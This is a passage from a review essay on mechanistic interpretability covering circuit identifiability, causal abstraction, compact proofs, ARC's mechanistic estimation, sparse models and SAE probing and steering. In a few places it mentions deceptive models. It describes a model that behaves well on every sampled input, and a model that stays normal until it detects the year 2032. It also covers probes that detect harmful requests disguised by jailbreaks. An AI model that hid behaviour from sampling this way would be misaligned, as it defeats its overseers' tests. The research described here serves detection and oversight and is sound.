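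The circuits probably differ partly because the test is lenient. With another search method, circuits selected only for choosing the right name shared as little as 6% of their connections. When they also had to match the model's probabilities for every token, they shared at least 34%.

Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, some using rare tokens and others common ones. The circuits for rare tokens had noticeably different connections. But connections found only with one kind of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common tokens also worked. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers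 trained small models to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. So different connections are weak evidence of different mechanisms. But this doesn't resolve the problem in the XOR networks, where the algorithms themselves differed.

### Mappings that can fit anything

Causal abstraction has a more basic weakness if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that different inputs produce different activation vectors in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some vector that leads to it.

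Roughly, the mapping can then identify the exact input from its activation vector, compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, and choose a vector that makes the network give that answer. The network passes the test even though the mapping, rather than the network, has carried out the algorithm.

This problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used small neural networks as mappings to fit an algorithm for the name-filling task to Pythia models with random weights. The fit reached 100% accuracy, even though the Pythia models had learned nothing. But the mappings failed on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training, which suggests that they had largely memorised the answers.

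One response is to allow only linear mappings between the explanation and the network, which should be enough if features are directions. Linear mappings fitted Pythia almost perfectly only once it was fully trained. But this restriction assumes that features are directions, and some seem to be curves.

Linear mappings can also find algorithms that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two-digit addition. In the sum 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so a person would carry a one. If a model has a variable for the carry and we replace its value with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, the model should answer 81. The researchers found two dimensions in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B where such swaps worked. But deleting those dimensions reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

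One direction in this two-dimensional space separated sums with a carry from sums without one. A perpendicular direction changed the model's answer by ten. The mapping had connected the two, although the model apparently doesn't. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could also explain why deleting the dimensions did so little damage. But they also used the carry direction to change the answer by amounts other than ten. In a Pythia model, they even made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

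### Combining tests, or accepting several answers

Each of these false positives failed another test. Yavuz's nearly constant neurons failed when he resampled them, the mappings for random networks failed on new names, and deleting the supposed carry variable barely affected addition. These failures are a strong reason to require an explanation to pass several different tests, as Méloux and colleagues recommend. They add that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one in their networks. Nobody has yet shown that any combination of tests would leave only one explanation of a language model.

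We may not need a single explanation. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations of a network could likewise be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control it. As with rival lists of features, this works only if the explanations also agree on the untested inputs and interventions we care about.

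Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate whether two models have equivalent explanations, they make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is close to 1 if they can't tell the difference and close to 0 if they always can.

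This method was tested on 600 small networks built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some networks sorted the list and others looked for duplicates. Pairs of networks that used different sorting algorithms had an average score of 0.43, while pairs of a sorting network and a duplicate-finding network scored 0.01. On the name-filling task, average scores were 0.73 or higher within the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The method doesn't require anyone to know the algorithm, but on real models it requires knowing which parts don't matter, so an error in identifying the circuit could lead to a wrong result.

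Another approach is to look for something unique by construction. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) treats a model's layers as steps in time and approximates the change from one layer to the next with a matrix. A matrix's eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise it, don't depend on the coordinates used to write it down. Dhor and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, researchers can recover the eigenvalues from data, with an error that halves when the number of samples quadruples. One of the three models they tested matched this rate.

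The numbers are of little use for explaining a model. The associated directions were worse than a standard statistical method at predicting the effects of ablations on the name-filling task. A comparison based on the numbers also classed two models as different when they differed only in their random seed. Dhor and Chen conclude that being uniquely identifiable does not make something readable to people. Their method can identify a model without showing how it works.

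### What a passed test licenses

A passed test supports a claim about the inputs, replacement values and kind of mapping that the researchers used. If ablating a circuit destroys a behaviour, the model depends on something in the circuit, but the circuit may not be specific to that behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks overlap heavily across unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but vary from one example to the next. A circuit that works in isolation is one way to produce the behaviour, but the intact model may use another. If an algorithm matches a network under every swap tried, it is a good candidate for what the network does, but other algorithms may match equally well.

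A demonstration in Cammarata's essay shows how much the wording matters. Asked a riddle about *The Lion King*, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar". When the researchers removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 24%. Removing 18 random neurons instead left the probability of "Scar" at 91%.

Yavuz ran similar experiments on three smaller models, using questions that require an intermediate step, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. He replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked that step above the right answer. He tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 and found that the whole group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with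 no neurons in common could each change the answer. Substituting activations from unrelated questions also substantially reduced the right answer's lead, so part of the effect probably came from disruption alone.

Yavuz didn't test the original 18 neurons, so his results don't refute the demonstration, which is good evidence that the group mattered to Qwen's answer to that riddle. To call them the neurons that store *The Lion King*, researchers would also need to show that the model needs all 18, that no other group would do, and that replacing their activations with those from a question about a different film has the same effect.

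## What full understanding looks like in very small networks

Researchers have come closest to meeting the strictest standards in networks that do one small job, such as adding two numbers. Such a network may have so few possible inputs that a computer can check an explanation on all of them, which nobody can do for a 32-billion-parameter model. Researchers also often know in advance what a good solution would look like.

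### Addition on a circle

The best-known early success is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (January 2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers (the standard design for language models, built from attention and MLP blocks) to do modular addition. The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 becomes 7. They trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those and got most of the other pairs wrong, but after around 10,000 passes through the training data it got nearly all of the others right too. This delayed jump in accuracy on unseen pairs is known as grokking.

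Nanda and colleagues worked out that the finished network adds by rotation. It turns each number a into a point on a circle, at an angle of w × a, where w is k/113 of a full turn for some whole number k. The attention and MLP blocks then combine the points for a and b into a point at the angle w(a + b), using an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

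Finally, each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One circle isn't enough to clearly separate the correct answer from every wrong one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is off by 112/113 of a turn, so it scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network therefore uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

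The evidence for this account is unusually good. The weights leading from the MLP neurons to the answers consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies. When the researchers replaced the network's output scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance level, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. The researchers therefore had a short description of a network with over 200,000 parameters, and a working replacement for part of it.

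Later in 2023, *The Clock and the Pizza*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, described a second way that similar networks can add. In the "pizza" method, the network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint between 5 and 9 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 o'clock, which is the right answer. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre. A network that uses it has to rely on its other circles for such pairs.

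Both methods put the numbers on circles, so someone who found the circles and labelled them correctly still wouldn't know how the network adds. Finding circles in a new kind of network doesn't show how that network adds either. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) reports circles in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time, and also reports that changing the relevant frequencies in the weights affects accuracy.

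### Turning an explanation into a proof

Nanda and colleagues supported their explanation with experiments. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove that a network is accurate. They trained 151 one-layer networks, each with about 8,000 parameters, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

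The networks all work in much the same way. In each one, a single attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to.

Each proof gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and its length is roughly the amount of computation needed to check it. Someone who understands nothing about the network can still run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives a perfect bound but a very long proof. Someone who understands it should be able to skip most of that work. Gross and colleagues therefore measure understanding by how short a proof can be and how tight a bound it gives. These are some of their results:

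| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The full explanation, with two parts simplified further | about 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof is four million times shorter than the first. It works because the order of the four numbers hardly matters to the network, and because it's enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers, allowing for the worst order.

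The shorter proofs lose so much because researchers have to assume that the parts of the network the explanation doesn't cover do as much damage as possible. In an ablation, they can replace those parts with typical values. Suppose 100 unexplained terms can each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, the total shift will usually be around 1, but a proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and say they are a key challenge for the approach. Some versions of their short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of less than 0.001%.

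Compact proofs are still a good way to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that they can grade any causal-mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it, and that they directly favour accuracy and simplicity. An explanation also can't pass because of a lucky choice of test inputs. But the standard is so strict that the account of these networks' main mechanism, which seems to be right, guarantees only about 70% accuracy for networks that are almost never wrong.

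### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton and Christiano work, holds that explaining why a network does well at a task means using the network's structure to derive a mechanistic estimate of its performance, rather than a guarantee.

A mechanistic estimate must not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the share of numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers at random and 520 of them do. Sampling would give an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimate might start from an argument that the split should be about even, and use the 1,000 results only to correct the count for those 1,000 numbers, so it would stay almost exactly at 50%. ARC cares about this difference because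 a deceptive model might behave well on every input that anyone samples.

ARC then compares the estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, running it on 10,000 random inputs will usually measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a set of small networks as test cases, described in *AlgZoo*. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. The networks in the family ARC has studied most read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

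### Ten parameters, 32 and 432

The smallest network that ARC works through has ten parameters and reads two numbers, x and y, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. It has two neurons, h and k, which it updates after each number. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which is easier to follow:

After x: h = ReLU(x), k = ReLU(−x)

After y: h′ = ReLU(y − h + k), k′ = ReLU(h − k − y)

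Score for the first position = h′ − k′, score for the second = k′ − h′

h − k always equals x, so h′ is ReLU(y − x), k′ is ReLU(x − y), and the two scores are y − x and x − y. For the inputs 5 and 3, h is 5 and k is 0, which makes h′ 0 and k′ 2. The first position scores −2 and the second scores 2, so the network correctly picks the 3.

The trained network's weights have the same signs but less tidy sizes. They divide the plane of input pairs (x, y) into six wedges. In four wedges, the network is always right. The other two contain the line x = y, and there the network compares a multiple of x with a multiple of y. The two multipliers agree to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when x and y are almost equal. These mistakes cover about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, which gives an error rate of roughly 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate and took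 only a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

ARC has a stricter test for full understanding, called surprise accounting. An explanation counts as full if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that training did, with both measured in bits. A yes-or-no check that was equally likely to go either way counts as one bit of surprise, and picking one network out of 2⁴⁰ random ones counts as 40 bits of selection. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them adds 14 bits of surprise. Comparing the multiples in the four easy wedges adds 4 more, and finding that they nearly match in the other two adds about 22, for a total of about 40. ARC thinks the surprise and the selection plausibly match here, because training probably had to make the multiples in those last two wedges almost equal.

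The number of wedges grows exponentially with the network's depth, so going through them one by one soon becomes impractical. For a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. ARC roughly matched sampling and thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, though it is less sure of this.

Researchers have not fully understood a network of 432 parameters that picks out the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They found simple formulas for five of its 16 neurons. One holds approximately the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and another holds how far the latest number falls short of the largest. These formulas suggested a way to find the second-largest number, by checking how the maximum changes when a number is left out. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving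 out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, and leaving out anything else doesn't change it, so 7 is the second-largest. A network the researchers built by hand to work this way was right 99% of the time, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their version. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have dense connections, and the small errors in the formulas matter more as the neurons get more complex.

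An accurate formula gives far more information about a neuron than a label does, but having these formulas for nearly a third of the neurons didn't lead to a competitive estimate of how often the network is right. ARC would regard such an estimate as a major research breakthrough.

Several readers attempted the challenge in the comments. One found that four neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that almost any ablation badly damages the network, so it seems to have no spare neurons. This reader then tracked which neurons are active at each step, reducing the calculation to a series of linear operations. Someone asked whether the argument could become an estimate of accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights rather than observed. The reader replied that it was getting close.

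### Large networks that have learned nothing

ARC's next result was for much larger networks, but with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) estimates the average output of such networks without running them on any inputs. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs, a bell curve for each one, and calculates how each layer changes it. For example, if the value a ReLU neuron receives follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The method tracks averages and correlations, and as many finer details of the distribution as the computing budget allows.

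For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons (about 330,000 weights), the best versions were around 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling, measured in arithmetic operations. ARC hasn't optimised the code, which is often slower than sampling in practice. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method has the greatest advantage on rare events, which are also what ARC most wants to predict. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of rare events with less than 30% error, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. The events were 100 times too rare for that many samples to detect.

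The Alignment Research Center (ARC) could therefore beat sampling on a random network with 330,000 weights, but not on a trained one with 432. Random weights have no particular structure, so general statistics describe their effects well. Training makes specific combinations of neurons matter, and a method that tracks only the simplest statistics will miss them. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares ARC's project to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case. The next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, perhaps with "advice" about which details to track. In its overview of the research, ARC admits that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

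Much of the effort is still going into the base case of random networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of these networks, according to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The second phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closed to entries on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

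### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to train a network so that people can read it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

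The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary, dense models that were equally good at predicting code.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in three steps:

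1. At the opening mark, one neuron in the first layer becomes positive for either kind of mark. Another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the text is ready to close, an attention head in a later layer attends to the position where the first neuron was active, and copies the value of the second.
3. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

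Unlike the first attribution graphs, this circuit has no error nodes, and the explanation includes attention. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine the circuit uses, so a person could look at all of them.

A second circuit helped predict one of the model's mistakes. It determines whether the model closes a list of numbers in Python with one bracket or, if the list is inside another, with two. It does this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one in ten, so Gao and colleagues expected the model to treat a long nested list as a simple one. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also caused the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list.

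The researchers hand-picked the three circuits they studied because they seemed simple, and each took about a day's work. They understood the third, which tracks the type of a variable, less completely. Some nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be understood individually, a far larger share than in dense models, so readable parts aren't limited to a few chosen circuits.

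Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A model can also be sparse in its activations rather than its weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) describes a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Each of its MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active on any token. Predictions of when a neuron would be active, based on its label, were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%, and a circuit of 11 neurons is enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. On 15 other prompts, the typical circuit had 12 neurons.

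The model is meant as a testbed, because researchers know which neurons make up each block's output. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained an SAE on the output of one block, with the right number of latents and the right number active at once. The directions it found still matched the neurons' true directions poorly, with an average similarity of 0.47, where 1 would be perfect. A transcoder reached 0.71. Its score was still at least 1.5 times the SAE's when the researchers changed the rule for which latents can be active, so its lead doesn't depend on having the same design as the block. They think the transcoder does better because it is trained to reproduce the block's computation, whereas the SAE is trained only to rebuild the output. This is direct evidence that an SAE can rebuild activations well with directions that aren't the network's own.

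### Whether any of this carries over to large models

ARC argues that large language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model fully will practically have to understand these tiny networks first. This seems mostly right as a test of methods, because we have little reason to trust a method with billions of parameters if it can't explain 432. But a large model doesn't have to solve the task in the same tangled way. It has room to handle different parts of the task separately, while a network with 16 neurons has to use all of them for every part.

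The sparse models provide some support for this. When Gao and colleagues made their models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models became more capable and easier to interpret. When Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina compressed one of their 8,192-neuron blocks into a dense block with 1,024 neurons, the typical dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones. So very small dense networks may be unusually hard to understand for their size, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The modular addition network has about 500 times as many parameters as ARC's 432-parameter network, but we understand it much better because it does everything with the same few rotations.

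Nearly all the successes, however, come from tasks with a short solution that researchers already knew or could easily guess. There is no standard method for flattering a user or deciding whether to deceive one, so researchers wouldn't know what to look for. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do some things in ways that can't be described simply. Compact proofs and mechanistic estimates also need an exact description of the possible inputs. This is easy to give for four numbers below 64, but none exists for the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC would be willing to learn about these questions from samples because, unlike a model's weights, they haven't been optimised to look good to us.

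Weight-sparse training is too expensive to produce a readable frontier model, so Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit for colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect. They hope to do the same for a narrow but important behaviour such as deception. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao also argues that researchers could learn from small readable models how to build larger ones.

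ARC is betting that explanations can scale as training has. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director writes that GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems at a high rate, but that nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks a good explanation very probably exists, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than training the model was. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

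## Do interpretable features help to predict and change behaviour?

Nobody can explain a large model as fully as researchers have explained the modular addition network. But a partial account can be useful, and many researchers now judge interpretable features by their practical uses. They have tried four main ones: detecting a concept in the activations, steering the model, discovering something nobody was looking for, and predicting what the model will do in a new situation. A latent can be good for one of these and useless or misleading for another.

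### A latent for French

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 ICML paper, describes a latent specific to French in Google's open model Gemma 3. Suppressing this latent stopped the model from producing French, but the model still understood French, and its general reasoning, as measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU, stayed intact.

Someone who knew only that the latent was labelled "French" could turn it off to stop the model from writing French. The model can still follow a question in French without the latent, but the label would probably lead them to predict that it couldn't. "Writing in French" would be a better label, but nobody could have chosen it just by reading the texts that activate the latent.

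*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that switching off French latents in Gemma 2 2B made the model much worse at predicting French text but had far less effect on other languages, and calls this a loss of "specific language capabilities". But a higher prediction loss on French text doesn't show whether the model has stopped understanding French or has only become less likely to write it. If the probability of the right French word falls from 50% to 5%, the loss on that word rises by ln 10, or about 2.3, whether the model no longer understands the sentence or has become more likely to continue in English. To tell these apart, researchers have to test comprehension in a way that doesn't require the model to write French.

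If someone suppresses a latent to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, the model might stop mentioning the subject but still contain the knowledge.

The experiment doesn't show where comprehension happens, because the researchers suppressed only one latent. Comprehension might depend on other latents or on the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which also studies how Gemma 3 chooses its output language, points out that editing the latents can't change that part.

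### Detecting a concept

If SAE latents are the concepts a model uses, they should be good for detecting those concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods, including SAEs and simpler methods that don't need one, on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. The concepts came from the labels of public SAE latents, so the SAE supposedly had a latent for every one.

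For each concept, a language model wrote texts that included it. The simpler methods could learn from 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. One of these methods, difference in means, takes the average activation vector of the texts with the concept, subtracts the average of those without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. The test also included near misses, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Wu and colleagues also tested most of the methods on steering, which they scored from 0 to 2.

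| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |

The latents did badly at detection mainly because of their labels. Choosing the latent that best separated the 144 examples, regardless of its label, raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. So the SAE usually had a latent that tracked the concept fairly well, but it wasn't the one with the matching label. Even the latents chosen this way only just beat counting words, which requires no access to the model's activations.

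These concepts were often simple, and probes had enough examples to learn them. Latents might be more useful when examples are scarce or misleading, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to pick up accidental patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or an athlete plays basketball. They trained probes on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between yes and no examples, and compared them with five standard methods applied directly to Gemma 2 9B's activations.

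Training many SAE probes and reporting whichever did best on the test can make SAEs look better than they are. To avoid this, the researchers picked the best method for each task using separate validation data, and only then ran the test. They did this with and without SAE probes among the available methods. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without SAE probes. Adding SAE probes also brought no meaningful average improvement when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, or made one answer much rarer than the other.

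The SAE probe did worse on average than an ordinary probe when up to half of the training labels were wrong, and it often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language. In these two further conditions, the probes were compared directly because validation data would have been misleading. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but describe a pattern in which SAEs first looked promising and the improvement disappeared once they found a strong simple method.

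Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task of obvious practical value, detecting whether a user wants the model's help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply), and tested the probes on prompts from new sources and on new jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text, such as a dangerous request that the user only wanted rewritten in capital letters.

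An ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents could, and it worked on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's rebuilt vectors also did significantly worse on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE leaves out some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent.

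Samuel Marks of Anthropic objected that these experiments don't test whether SAEs break activations down correctly. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts isn't necessarily more robust. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been fine, but such a large one suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concepts. A commenter suggested that the model might instead have its own concept that resembles harmful intent but covers slightly different cases. A latent for that concept would match human labels less well than a probe, even though it described the model better.

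I don't think the results can settle this, and it hardly matters for someone building a monitor. If they have labelled examples of what the monitor should catch, the evidence favours an ordinary probe. Without labelled examples they can't train a probe, and the labels on latents then have a real advantage. Marks gives the example of a classifier that guesses people's professions partly from their gender. He and his colleagues removed the gender cue without any data labelled by gender, by reading the labels of the latents the classifier used and deleting the irrelevant latents. But simply deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to do well too.

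### Steering

Wu and colleagues tested steering by having the model answer ordinary instructions while they pushed it towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 1.2. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is also zero, so an answer that talks only about the bridge and ignores the instruction gets no credit.

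By this measure, asking for the concept in a prompt scored more than five times as high as steering with a latent. The comparison is a little unfair because developers train these models to follow prompts, but difference in means, another steering method, also beat the latents. Probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A direction that separates two groups of texts may not affect the rest of the model.

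Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs by relying on bad labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, and matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent. On several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches for each forum, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from the whole list. Their results therefore show that some SAE latents steer well and have accurate labels, but don't establish that this is typical. They also call steering a form of "controlled damage", which they think makes it less useful in a real product than in research.

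In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a modest tendency for SAEs with more interpretable latents to be better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs of five types on three models, then scored each SAE on how well its labels predicted when its latents were active and on how well those latents steered. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, which means that if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one is better at steering about 65% of the time.

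To find latents that steer well, the researchers then amplified each one and measured how much the model's confidence in its next token changed. Keeping only latents with large changes roughly doubled the steering scores. It also reduced the correlation between interpretability and steering to 0.08. The more interpretable SAE of a pair steered better only about 54% of the time, which could be due to chance. This is a good reason not to choose an SAE for steering by its label scores. However, the test compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't show that the well-labelled latents within one SAE steer no better than the others.

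Steering a feature can also affect more than the property it is labelled with. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues generated sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment and subject area. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. In SAEs for Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, most latents tracked only one property, though each property was spread over at least ten latents.

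The researchers steered with the best latent for each value of a property and used probes on the model's last layer to measure what changed. The intended property changed, but so did many others, even though these latents were clean by the usual standards. For most of the SAEs, the average selectivity was about 0.3 or lower, which means roughly that the unwanted changes added up to at least three times the intended one. When the researchers steered with two latents at once, the effects were almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. The side effects can therefore be predicted from measurements of each latent's effects, but not from the labels.

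A latent's effect on behaviour depends on how later parts of the model use it, so information about its connections should help to predict that effect. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested this at Anthropic in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active latents that seemed to be about green, since both were active on green-related text and directly favoured green-related words in the output. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

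Their connections to later latents explained the difference. The effective latent fed into latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other fed into latents for the colour codes used in web pages. The researchers therefore predicted that this second latent would matter for a question about the code for green, and suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

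They then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each latent. Adding the words that each latent made more likely and its connections to later latents improved the score to 0.355. In a group of five, that moves the right latent from an average position of about 2.8 to 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. The improvement is modest and the sample is small. The first score may be more striking, because researchers normally label latents using the texts that activate them, and here those texts were hardly better than guessing for finding the latent that mattered.

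### Discovering something unexpected

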